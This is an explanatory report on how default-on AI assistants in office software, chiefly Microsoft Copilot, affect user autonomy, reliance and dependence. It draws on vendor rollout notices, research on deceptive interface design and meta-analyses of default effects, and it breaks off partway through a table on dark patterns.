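# How default AI assistance in productivity software shapes user autonomy and reliance

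## What do default assistance, reliance and dependence mean?

Default AI assistance is help from an AI system that a program provides unless somebody turns it off. Software companies build AI assistants into word processors, mail clients, meeting tools and code editors. These assistants generally run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, and they can draft a letter, summarise a thread of messages, write up a meeting or finish a line of code. Some run only when a person calls for them, while others are already running when a document opens. A default assistant may introduce people to a useful tool they would otherwise have missed, or it may leave them relying on one they would never have chosen. Distinguishing these outcomes requires care with the words "default", "reliance" and "dependence", because each has several meanings in ordinary use.

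For example, a housing officer at a city council opens her word processor to write to a tenant about a late repair. Before she types anything, three paragraphs of grey text appear, with a button for keeping them. She didn't ask for a draft and wasn't asked whether she wanted one, though she may well be glad of it.

### Five defaults behind one letter

A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. In *Smart Defaults*, a paper on the ethics of marketing, Smith, Goldstein and Johnson (2009) point out that some defaults are so well hidden that people may not know they have a choice. Their example is an operating system that comes with a web browser, which in turn comes with a search engine. Many users may not know about the alternatives. The officer's grey paragraphs depend on several settings of this kind.

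The assistant was installed by default on the officer's computer because it came with the word processor. The council also pays for it by default, perhaps through a subscription to the whole office suite. The officer never sees this payment default, but it gives her managers a reason to want staff to use the assistant. A visibility default determines whether a button or panel for the assistant appears on her screen.

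Assistance also differs in what triggers it. On-request assistance appears only when the user calls for it. Proactive assistance is help that the software offers or carries out without a request. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for describing AI systems, includes a five-step scale on which a "consultant" takes a substantive role only when a human invokes it, while an "expert" leads the interaction and the human gives guidance or does subtasks. The officer's assistant does not fully fit either description. It started without being asked, as an expert would, but it has only displayed text that she can delete. Who starts and how much the assistant then does are separate questions, and a setting can change one without changing the other.

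The last default concerns whether the assistant has permission to act, such as by sending the letter, filing it, or changing the date of the repair in the council's records. Engineers often call this autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an AI agent to operate without user involvement, and treats that extent as a design decision. A confirmation button does not guarantee that the user controls what happens. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that a person who keeps the final choice over using something an AI has made does not necessarily control the action it carries out. If pressing "send" also books a contractor, the officer has approved a letter but also triggered a booking.

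Organisations can easily change one of these settings without changing the others. A council can pay for an assistant but hide it, or show the button but leave automatic drafting off. Saying that "the AI is on by default" therefore omits most of the relevant detail, such as whether users can see the assistant and whether it drafts automatically.

### Who sets them

The vendor, the administrator and the user may each influence a setting. The vendor chooses the initial setting. The administrator, who sets the software's options for an organisation's staff, can keep or change it, and can sometimes lock it. The user can choose only among the options that remain. The default a user sees is therefore often chosen by someone in another building or country.

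A default may also be set without anyone having considered it. Inattention means keeping a setting because one has not thought about it, rather than because one prefers it, and administrators can be as inattentive as anyone else. Smith and colleagues describe a large manufacturer whose ordering website accidentally preset the cheapest option at every step, which harmed both the firm and its customers.

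Buyers who dislike the features one car maker has preset have some protection, because they can look at another maker's cars. The officer lacks that protection because the council bought the software she works in, so she cannot choose to write her letters in a different word processor.

The vendor cannot avoid the problem by leaving the assistant off, because that is a default too. As Smith and colleagues remark, "somebody must set the default." The closest a vendor can come to having no default is active choice, a design that preselects nothing and requires the user to pick an option. The word processor would ask the officer, when she first opens it, whether she wants drafts automatically, only when she asks, or never.

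Requiring people to choose is often the respectful solution, but the legal scholar Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, objects that some people prefer not to choose because they are busy, think they lack the knowledge, or do not want the responsibility. An institution that insists on an answer overrides that preference for their supposed good. He finds it more appealing to ask the question but let people decline it and take a default. In *Deciding by Default*, Sunstein argues that the best approach depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors, and that active choice looks best where people want to choose, their situations differ and learning is important. The officer could answer one question about drafting in a few seconds, but answering forty questions about forty features would take her all morning.

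*Choice without awareness*, the later published version of the marketing paper, raises the further difficulty that people sometimes have no established preference for an active choice to reveal. Someone who has never used a drafting assistant may not know what she is accepting or turning down.

Three more terms describe how a setting influences users. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing any option or changing its price much. Friction is the steps, time and attention needed to carry out a choice, such as switching a feature off. A deceptive pattern, or dark pattern, is an interface design that steers users towards what benefits the provider by misleading, pressuring or obstructing them. Automatic drafting with a plain "turn this off" option beside the text is a nudge with little friction. If the switch is four menus down under a misleading name,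 the same default starts to look like a deceptive pattern, though philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

### Three parts of autonomy

Human autonomy here means the capacity to direct one's work by one's own reasons, with real options and the competence to use them. Philosophers do not agree on how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two recurring families of conditions: competency (such as rational thought and self-control) and authenticity (acting on desires and values that are in some sense one's own). In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add agency, which they define as the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. They acknowledge that research on people and AI has no consensus definition.

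Even shared terms can mislead, because they are used in different senses. *How autonomy is understood in discussions on the ethics of nudging* (Vugts, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2018) identifies three conceptions of autonomy in that debate: freedom of choice, agency, and self-constitution, which concerns a person's identity and self-chosen goals. It defines agency as the capacity to deliberate and decide what to choose, which is closer to what Bengio and colleagues classify as competence. For office software, a simpler division is enough: having options, choosing for one's own reasons, and keeping the competence to act.

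Automatic drafting formally leaves the officer's options intact, since she can still delete the text and write her own. In practice, she has fewer options if only the administrator can stop the drafts, or if she doesn't know that anyone can. Smith and colleagues hold that autonomy is clearly diminished when people don't know they have a choice, or when opting out seems prohibitively burdensome. A default can also give her more options. If she finds formal letters hard to write, the grey text may show her a way of working that she would not have looked for.

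Her reasons are harder to observe. Suppose the draft opens by explaining why the council is not at fault, and she leaves that opening in. She may have judged it right. Or she may have taken its presence as a recommendation, felt that deleting a finished paragraph would be a loss, or lacked the energy to start again. The last three possibilities match the explanations Smith and colleagues give for why defaults influence people in general (implied endorsement, cognitive bias and effort). The difference matters because the same letter goes out in all four cases, but only in the first did she keep the opening because she thought it was right.

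An autonomous person need not decide everything afresh. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, on whom Smith and colleagues draw, defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept or change them. His example is Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can resist the sirens. An officer exercises this capacity when she thinks it over and gives routine letters to the assistant so that she can spend more time visiting tenants. Autonomy can also differ between parts of a person's life. The Stanford entry mentions smokers who are autonomous in general but, on some accounts, helpless about smoking. Similarly, one can ask whether the officer is autonomous in her letter-writing without judging the rest of her life.

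Effects on competence take the longest to appear. To direct her correspondence, the officer must be able to tell a good letter from a bad one and write a decent one if necessary. Bengio and colleagues use the term cognitive offloading for delegating mental tasks to outside systems or other people. Offloading frees attention for other things but reduces engagement with the task itself. A default that offloads every first draft could gradually reduce her competence even if every menu option remains available.

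### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

Reliance is using the assistant's output or actions as part of one's own work. This behavior is distinct from trust, which is a feeling. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so the officer may distrust the draft but still send it because the workday is nearly over.

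Overreliance is accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong or worse than one's own. If the draft letter promises a repair within 28 days when the council's rule is 14, and she sends it, she has overrelied. If she corrects the number and keeps the rest, she has relied on the assistant without overrelying. This definition is close to the usual threshold in research on AI-assisted decisions, which *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) summarises as accepting an output that was wrong or harmful. The definition here also includes output that is worse than one's own, because a draft can get every fact right and still be colder than the letter she would have written.

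*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. It adopts an existing definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but is only complying, not relying on it appropriately.

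Dependence is being unable or unwilling to do a task without the assistant when one could otherwise do it. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a similar line between overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and "overdependence", a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. The officer could accept only sound drafts for two years and then be unable to start a letter when the service fails. A new colleague could accept a wrong deadline from the assistant on their first morning, before any dependence has formed. Dependence also comes in degrees. The scale in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) runs from people who treat AI as one tool among many and function normally without it to people who have difficulty functioning, and feel distress, when it is unavailable.

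The words "could otherwise do" exclude abilities the person would not have had without the software. If the officer has never known Polish and uses the assistant to write to a Polish-speaking tenant, she has gained an ability and lost none. But the definition should cover a trainee who would by now have learned to write repair letters if the software had not written them all.

Reliance is often sensible, and letting a skill go sometimes is too. Ibrahim and colleagues use the example of the calculator. Losing speed at mental arithmetic seems a small worry because the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that language models are different because they are not yet reliably correct across the tasks people give them, and because the skills at stake, such as critical reasoning, writing and judgement, underlie much else that a person does.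 The second point is the better reason for treating the officer's letters differently from her sums, because it still holds as the models become more reliable.

### From a setting to a dependence

The suspicion about default assistance amounts to a causal claim with five steps.

| Step | Meaning | The officer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A setting applies because the user has done nothing | Automatic drafting is on |
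| Exposure | The user meets the assistant | Grey paragraphs appear on the page |
| Use | The user calls on the assistant or takes up what it offers | She keeps the draft and starts editing |
| Reliance | The output becomes part of the user's work | The tenant receives a letter built on the draft |
| Dependence | The user cannot or will not do the task alone | When the service is down, she puts the letter off |

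Each step can happen without the next. She may ignore the grey text for years, try it for a week and give up, or use it for dull letters while writing enough difficult ones herself to stay in practice. We can therefore infer little about the other steps from evidence about one, and a vendor's figure for "use" may not measure use if the program counts every draft that appears. An assistant with permission to act can also skip a step, because its actions become part of her work before she has taken up anything.

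She might have grown just as dependent on the assistant if every setting had been off at the start and a colleague had recommended it. Blaming the default means claiming that people in her position would have depended on the assistant less under a different setting.

### When dependence is manufactured

Manufactured dependence is dependence that the provider's design caused and that the user would not have accepted in an informed, free choice. If the officer would have agreed to automatic drafts after being told plainly that in a year she would write more slowly unaided but have an extra hour each day for visits, her dependence is not manufactured, even though the design caused it. Dependence may also fall outside the definition if the council halves her team and she can keep up with the post only by using the assistant. She might never have agreed to that, but the staffing cut caused her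 dependence, and the word processor's design may have had little to do with it. Mixed cases will be common. For example, if the vendor ships automatic drafting switched off and the council turns it on for everyone, much of the responsibility moves to the council.

Neither condition involves the vendor's intent. A vendor can manufacture dependence through carelessness, which is also how the firm with the cheapest-option website harmed its customers. A vendor that hopes for dependence may also fail to produce any.

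The condition about acceptance is the harder one to apply because it concerns a choice that was never made. Smith and colleagues offer a useful proxy in describing a benign default as the option most people would pick if they had to choose with nothing preset. Researchers can ask people which option they would pick, but the majority's answer doesn't represent the minority who would have refused, and people are hardly free to answer as they wish when a manager is watching. Timing also matters, because after a year of grey paragraphs the officer may sincerely prefer them, and the default itself may have caused part of that preference.

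## How does office software switch AI on, and how can users switch it off?

In 2025 and 2026, software companies turned on many AI features without being asked, then reversed or softened a few of those decisions after complaints. Microsoft's changes are the easiest to follow because the company notifies administrators in advance and an outside archive keeps successive versions of the notices. Its assistant, Copilot, appears in the Microsoft 365 programs Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook (email) and Teams (meetings).

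### An app that installs itself

In a notice first published in September 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that, unless they opted out, Windows computers with its desktop office programs would also get the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, a separate program for search, chat and AI agents. According to a Microsoft FAQ, a computer qualifies once its office programs reach a version released in early December 2025. The app then installs in the background within about a week for everyone who uses that computer.

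Microsoft (2026) blamed an unspecified "technical issue" for a pause in the app's automatic installation, and on 16 March 2026 it told administrators to install the app by other means for the time being. The automatic installation restarted in mid-June, and Microsoft planned to finish it by mid-July. Customers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) are exempt. The exemption depends on the organisation's account, not the computer's location, so an American company's laptop gets the app even in France.

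Only an administrator can block the app before it installs automatically, using a setting that Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) locates four levels down in the administrators' website. An employee can uninstall the app afterwards, and it should stay off the device because Microsoft says the automatic installation happens only once per device.

During the pause, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, criticised the rollout in a blog post. Windows Central's *Repeated choices to serve their business over their customers* reports Mozilla's complaint that the app arrived "with no prompt and no consent", and that Microsoft had used automatic installation, a dedicated Copilot key on new keyboards and default settings to force behaviour. Mozilla also objected that Microsoft's retreats after a backlash teach people that "their only real move is to complain". The complaint about consent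 is fair as far as individual users are concerned, though an organisation's administrator could decline the app. Mozilla also competes with Microsoft, and much of its post concerns how Windows steers people towards Microsoft's browser, Edge.

Mozilla presents its own browser as a better example. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, has a single switch that blocks all the browser's AI features, and Mozilla has said the choice carries over when Firefox updates. Users still have to opt out, so the switch helps only those who know about it, but it shows that a vendor can let people refuse AI with one click.

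### Paying for the assistant and seeing it

In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its personal and family subscriptions and raised their prices. Eligible subscribers could switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot, but they might see that option only when they began to cancel. The same month, Google added its assistant, Gemini, to the business plans for Google Workspace, its suite of mail and office programs, and raised their prices. Gemini had previously been a paid extra. Organisations on these plans now pay for Gemini whether or not they use it.

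From December 2025, Microsoft moved the Copilot button from the ribbon (the strip of commands along the top of the window) to a floating position in the bottom right-hand corner of the document. This was the company's most contested change to the assistant's visibility. Microsoft's stated reason, in *Updated UI for Copilot Chat entry point*, is that the move makes the assistant easier to discover and use. The rollout began with some business users who had no paid Copilot licence.

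Many people hated the floating Copilot button. Users could dock it at the side of the window, but WinCentral reports that it could float back after certain actions. In May 2026, Windows Latest (2026) reported that Microsoft would let people move the button after what the site called a massive backlash, and by late June Microsoft was returning it to the ribbon. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft admits forcing the floating Copilot button on Office users*, Microsoft had seen people interact with Copilot more once the button floated. That increase is hard to interpret because it can include both people who discovered they wanted Copilot and people who clicked the button by accident because it was in the way.

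Other ways of hiding Copilot are temporary. Office Watch's *Turn Copilot Off in Microsoft 365* describes an Excel option that hides the icon until the user reopens the document, and a drafting prompt on Word's blank page that the user can close for that occasion only.

### Meetings, mail and phones

When someone starts a transcript during a Teams meeting, the software by default also starts its meeting AI, which writes notes and a recap. Starting the AI likewise starts a transcript. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a control in the meeting toolbar for turning the AI on and off. In July, *Microsoft Teams just made it easier to shut down Copilot* (Endicott, 2026) presented the control as a clear way to switch meeting AI off, but it had not yet been released. Microsoft (2026) had planned to begin the release in early June and, after repeated delays, scheduled it for the second half of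 September.

By August, Microsoft had added that turning the AI off with this control would also turn off recording and transcription, so that the AI could not access either. An organiser therefore cannot have a transcript without the AI, and Microsoft advises against using transcription in meetings that must avoid AI. Only organisers and presenters with a paid licence get the control. If the housing officer joins a meeting about a tenant's health as an ordinary participant, she sees an indicator that the AI is running. She can ask the organiser to stop it, but she can't stop it herself.

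Google's "smart features" setting lets Gmail, Chat and Meet process a person's messages to provide things like suggested replies and summaries. The setting is off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default in most other places. A person who turns it off to avoid the newest AI features also loses older ones they may have used for years, such as the sorting of mail into tabs.

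Owners of newer iPhones and Macs at first had to turn on Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, themselves. With the system updates of January 2025 (iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3), Apple began turning it on during set-up, and owners could turn it off afterwards with one switch in the settings. Some users who had turned it off reported that the next small update, in February, turned it back on.

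### Claude arrives in Copilot

A default can also change which company's AI runs behind an unchanged button, and therefore where the officer's letters go. This default is separate from the five behind her letter, because the assistant is already installed, paid for and visible.

In January 2026 Microsoft turned on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in Copilot for most of its business customers, and said this gave them a choice between leading models. It left Claude off in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). At the time, Claude was outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data in the EU and EFTA.

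The exception shrank over the year. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a Microsoft notice under which Claude became the default for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint in those same regions from 4 May, with Word to follow in the summer. But in another notice, about editing in Word, Microsoft described Claude as off there until an administrator enabled it. An administrator who had read only one of the notices could easily have been wrong about the council's settings.

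On 5 November, Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, announced that Claude would move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) still described Claude as disabled by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog (2026) reported in *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would turn it on by default there on 9 December. The UK default changes on the same day, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026), but Anthropic processes UK data in the United States, whereas EU and EFTA customers are due to get local processing.

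On 9 December, Claude will turn on for everyone in organisations whose administrators have never changed the setting, but it will stay off where administrators have explicitly turned it off. Microsoft is also retiring the option to allow Claude only inside programs such as Word and Excel. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) notes that organisations using this option will move to "All users" unless they choose another setting first.

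Those last organisations are the troubling case because their administrators may have deliberately limited Claude, and Microsoft will replace that limit with the widest setting available. Moving them to "No users" would also have been disruptive, since staff already using Claude in Excel would have lost it overnight. But administrators would soon have heard about that, while people are unlikely to complain about a wider permission they haven't noticed.

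To refuse or limit Claude, a global administrator opens the Microsoft 365 admin centre, goes to Copilot and then Settings, finds the page for AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors (companies that handle customer data under Microsoft's contracts), and sets Anthropic to "No users" or to selected groups. They can still do this after 9 December. The officer can't change this setting, though in some parts of Copilot Claude runs only if she selects it. If her council's administrator is on holiday for the month, the council will have accepted Claude without anyone there deciding to.

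Microsoft leaves some AI models off by default. Anthropic keeps data from its most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, usually for up to 30 days, so Microsoft keeps those models off everywhere until an administrator opts in.

### Getting Copilot out of Word

Suppose the officer wants no AI in Word. Several routes exist, and each leaves something behind.

| Route | Who can take it | What it turns off | What it leaves or costs |
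|---|---|---|---|
| File > Options > Copilot, clear "Enable Copilot", restart Word | User | Copilot in one program on one device | Copilot stays on in Excel, PowerPoint and on other devices |
| File > Account > Account Privacy > Manage Settings, turn off experiences that analyse content | User | Copilot across the Office programs | Suggested replies, text predictions, slide design ideas and automatic image descriptions go too |
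| File > Options > Customize Ribbon, clear Copilot | User | The button | Copilot still appears in places such as the right-click menu |
| Office policy that disables the same content-analysing experiences | Administrator | Copilot on managed computers | The separate Copilot app can still install |
| Opt-out for the Copilot app | Administrator | Automatic installation of the app | Copilot inside Word is unaffected |

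Microsoft's main instructions for switching AI off with a checkbox are for people signed in with a personal account, not a work account. The checkbox applies to one program on one device, so someone who uses four programs on two computers has to repeat the steps eight times. Outlook has its own switch, except in the classic Windows version, which has none. Users can instead change a privacy setting once and have it take effect everywhere, but Microsoft warns that this also disables other features they may want. Microsoft treats blocking the app as a separate task for administrators.

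At some workplaces, switching AI off also involves making a request. Purdue University's *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps* tells staff to send a ticket to their support team, who add the person's account to a group for which Copilot's pinned button is disabled. This can take up to a day, and the university advises staff to change the settings in each program themselves while they wait.

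It is less clear whether these opt-outs survive an update. Microsoft says that clearing the checkbox removes the icon until the user re-enables Copilot, which implies that the choice should last. Windows Latest reported in June 2026 that Copilot buttons had reappeared in ribbons and sidebars after recent updates. The updates may have reset the checkbox, or they may have added buttons in places the old setting never covered. Either way, the officer has to find out how to turn Copilot off again.

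### Ninety screenshots

Other companies besides Microsoft do this, and the best attempt to describe the wider pattern is *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025). The three researchers, based in France, gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI-related changes in the interfaces of 53 programs and apps. They collected systematically for four months from September 2024, drawing on the software they used daily, social media, colleagues, friends and family, and open calls on Mastodon from an account with just over 1,000 followers. They kept only features explicitly presented as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI.

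The three then grouped the examples and gave each group a tag, such as "takes up space", "magic" or "unremovable". Once they had settled on the tags, they applied them to the whole collection. Finally, they compared their findings with an ontology of deceptive patterns that Gray and colleagues published in 2024. That ontology merges earlier lists by academics and regulators into one vocabulary, arranged in levels from broad strategies, such as obstruction, to specific tricks.

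Beignon and colleagues found two broad strategies. One gives AI features prominence over everything else in the interface and takes four forms.

AI features are prominent. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, they took up nearly a third of a toolbar. Adobe Photoshop showed users a pop-up about generative AI and, after they closed it, a second message about the same feature. The researchers match these designs to the patterns Gray and colleagues call "visual prominence" and "nagging".

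The features also get special treatment. Snapchat's AI assistant looks like any other conversation, but it stays at the top of the list even if the user never writes to it, and the user cannot remove it. This matches "false hierarchy", where a design ranks options that should be equal.

AI features can also interfere with work that has nothing to do with AI. Pressing the space bar in Notion can open the assistant by accident. On the search engine Qwant, a large box of AI-generated text pushed the ordinary results down the page, so people had to scroll further to reach them. This interference matches "adding steps", a form of obstruction.

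The fourth form is activation by default. The exercise app Strava added AI comments to people's activities with no way to turn them off, and YouTube began dubbing videos automatically. Both are close to the permission to act described earlier, since the software does something with people's material before they ask. Notion put an AI summary field in every new database. Users could delete the other fields but could only "ignore" this one. Elsewhere, the option to refuse was often worded as "maybe later". The researchers class these as "bad defaults".

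Companies' other strategy is to present AI features in a flattering way. They mark the features with sparkles and mauve gradients, as if they were magic, or give them names that suggest a helpful colleague, such as Copilot and Companion. Qwant called its AI answer a "flash" response even though it appeared well after the ordinary search results. Beignon and colleagues classify this as "emotional or sensory manipulation" and argue that vague promises of magic make a poor result harder to criticise.

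The collection shows that many well-known companies use these designs, but not how common the designs are. The researchers say their sample leans towards the mostly American software they use themselves, so they give no counts or percentages. An open call for examples of pushy AI also favours pushy examples. Since they collected only AI features, they can't compare them with the way the same companies launched other features, such as video calls or cloud storage, which were also promoted heavily. They didn't study users either, so they can't tell whether anyone noticed these designs or used AI more because of them. Some of the interfaces had already changed by the time they submitted the paper.

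The label "bad defaults" is also open to dispute. The ontology defines a bad default as one that goes against the user's interests, and people disagree about whether AI assistance does. Beignon and colleagues answer partly by appealing to the environment, arguing that energy-hungry features harm everyone in the long run, including the people who use them. A reader who doubts that argument, or who thinks the assistant is worth the electricity, could accept every screenshot as accurate and still reject the label. The researchers concede that the patterns "are not deceptive per se", because people generally know when they are using an AI feature. They object that companies use their power over software people already depend on to make those people adopt something new.

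### Why vendors do it

Vendors publicly defend these defaults mostly as a way to help people discover features. Microsoft restarted the automatic installation so that people could "easily discover and engage with productivity-enhancing features", and it gave much the same reason for the floating button. This argument has some merit, since office programs contain hundreds of commands that most people never find. Lamanna argues for Claude on slightly different grounds, saying that the best model for a task can change and that organisations benefit from having several under one set of controls. Beignon and colleagues accept that some designers may sincerely want to bring AI to people who would otherwise miss it.

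The companies also need people to use their AI features. Windows Latest puts the share of Microsoft 365 users who pay for Copilot at roughly 3.3%, and describes the floating button as an attempt to raise it. The button went first to people without a paid licence, which fits that explanation. It also fits the aim of helping users discover the assistant, since those people were the least likely to know it. According to Beignon and colleagues, high usage also helps providers justify price increases, and visible AI features make them look up to date to investors and customers who expect it.

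A vendor may add an AI button to help users discover the assistant or to earn money from its use, so we can infer little from the button's first appearance. Once a person has seen the assistant and declined it, the discovery motive gives no reason to bring the button back, offer "maybe later" in place of "no", or make the person repeat the refusal in every program. A vendor paid for usage does have a reason to do these things. Microsoft's one-time app installation, which isn't repeated after a user uninstalls the app, fits the discovery motive rather well, but Word's drafting prompt, which the user can close only temporarily, fits it badly.

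## How strongly do defaults steer people, and for how long?

A vendor that turns an assistant on by default expects many people to leave it on. Research on pensions, organ donation and shopping supports that expectation, but the effect varies widely and can shrink over time. The closest evidence from software comes from an experiment with search engines.

### Why people keep what they are given

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) explain default effects in much the same three ways as Smith and colleagues: effort, implied endorsement, and the default's role as a reference point.

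To change a default, a user has to compare the options as well as find the right menu. If the housing officer keeps the automatic drafts, she only has to decide whether they are good enough.

A default's force as an endorsement depends on trust in whoever set it. The officer may assume that the council's IT department examined the assistant and wants staff to use it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted those who had set them.

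People feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so the reference point can favor keeping drafting on or keeping it off. If drafting is on, the officer thinks of the drafts she would lose by turning it off, but if it is off, she may think first of the control she would give up by turning it on.

Inattention is a fourth explanation, and it calls for a different remedy than effort does. A one-click switch helps someone who finds the menus too much trouble, but someone who has forgotten the menus exist needs a reminder or a question.

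Hurry probably makes defaults stronger. In the first of four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), online participants received a ten-cent bonus and chose whether to donate it to a children's cancer charity. Half had to click to stop the donation, and the rest had to click to make it. In later experiments the researchers controlled how long people had to decide, sometimes allowing only two seconds. Overall, the default steered quick decisions and had little or no effect on slower ones. Ten cents is a trivial sum, though, and hurry cannot be the whole explanation, because pension defaults influence people who have plenty of time to decide.

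### The average effect and its spread

Most experiments on defaults compare an opt-out version of a choice, where an option applies unless the person refuses it, with an opt-in version, where it applies only if the person asks for it. Researchers often express the difference as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between the two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

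Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets from 55 studies, with 73,675 participants, and found that defaults had an average effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points on average.

The default clearly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced it in two. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation in results, so most of it must come from differences in the defaults themselves or the situations in which people met them. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and apparently worse for environmental choices.

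To see which mechanism mattered most, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would have triggered effort, endorsement and the reference point. Defaults were stronger where the coders saw more endorsement or a clearer reference point, but the effort ratings were unrelated to the strength of the default. Effort may still matter, because the coders were guessing at what went on in participants' minds, and few of the experiments made it very hard to opt out. Governments and companies sometimes do. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a requirement for a notarised statement.

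Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with active choice, where nothing is preset, so their 27-point average cannot show how much opt-out defaults raise uptake and how much opt-in defaults lower it. In an online experiment on organ donation that White and colleagues recount, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preset. Compared with active choice, the opt-out default raised agreement by three points and the opt-in default lowered it by 37. A vendor's figures would be ambiguous in the same way. If far more people use an assistant when it starts switched on, the "on" setting may be pushing people who don't want it, or the "off" setting may have been holding back people who do.

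### What survives the dispute over publication bias

Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Researchers have argued about how much this publication bias distorts the evidence on nudges, including defaults.

The argument began with *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which combined more than 200 studies and found that nudges had an average effect of *d* = 0.45. A later version lowered this to 0.43. Defaults had a larger effect than the average, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of moderate publication bias but still concluded that nudges work across many areas of life.

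Two replies in the same journal disagreed. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data by combining several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predict the results well. The average effect fell to 0.04. It fell almost to zero for nudges that provide information, such as labels, and for those that help people carry out their intentions, such as reminders.

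The result was less clear for "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults. Their corrected average effect was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence did not favour either an effect or no effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. Neither figure is an estimate for defaults alone, because the group also includes other techniques, such as changing the range of options.

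The other reply came from Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. With their three corrections, estimates of the average nudge effect ranged from −0.01 to 0.08. But they named defaults as an exception to the title's claim, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

The exception therefore depends on how reliable that meta-analysis is, and one comparison supports it. Szaszi and colleagues used trim and fill, a method that estimates which studies are missing from a lopsided set of results and adds them back. This cut the average effect of nudges to 0.08. Jachimowicz and colleagues had earlier applied the same method to defaults, and it raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing studies seemed to have large effects. That is reassuring, but such methods can mislead when studies differ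 as much as these do, so it would be rash to rely on the 0.80.

Critics have since criticized the corrected averages too. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the effects in the nudge data are positive, and that the corrected average comes out near zero only because the models assume effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. That assumption implies that many nudges backfired and that nobody published the results. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit one in which most nudges have tiny positive effects, a few have large ones, and far fewer results are missing.

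Replication Index also shows how *d* can overstate an effect. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, which inflated *d* by artificially reducing the spread of results. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

Replication Index's corrected estimate for the positive results is 0.37 (range 0.14 to 0.60). This supports the claim that some nudges work, which Maier and colleagues also accept. The estimate is less useful to someone planning a new nudge, who cannot know in advance whether the result will be positive.

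Broader reviews have also found small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses covering incentives and training as well as nudges, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a similar analysis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges, most of them low quality, in which the corrected average was indistinguishable from zero.

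Defaults probably have a real effect on average, and probably a larger one than most nudges, but the published estimate of 0.68 may well be too high. It is not a reliable basis for predicting what will happen when a particular company switches on a particular feature.

### Adding pressure to a default

Making refusal tedious also seems to steer people. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.67 for added inconvenience and 0.58 for defaults, but these averages are based on only five results for inconvenience and 14 for defaults.

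In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told American adults that they were being enrolled in a data-protection plan of doubtful value, then varied how hard it was to decline and measured how many accepted.

| Version | How people could refuse | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A plain choice between accepting and declining | 11.3% |
| Mild deceptive patterns | Acceptance carried a "recommended" label, and refusal took extra steps | 25.8% |
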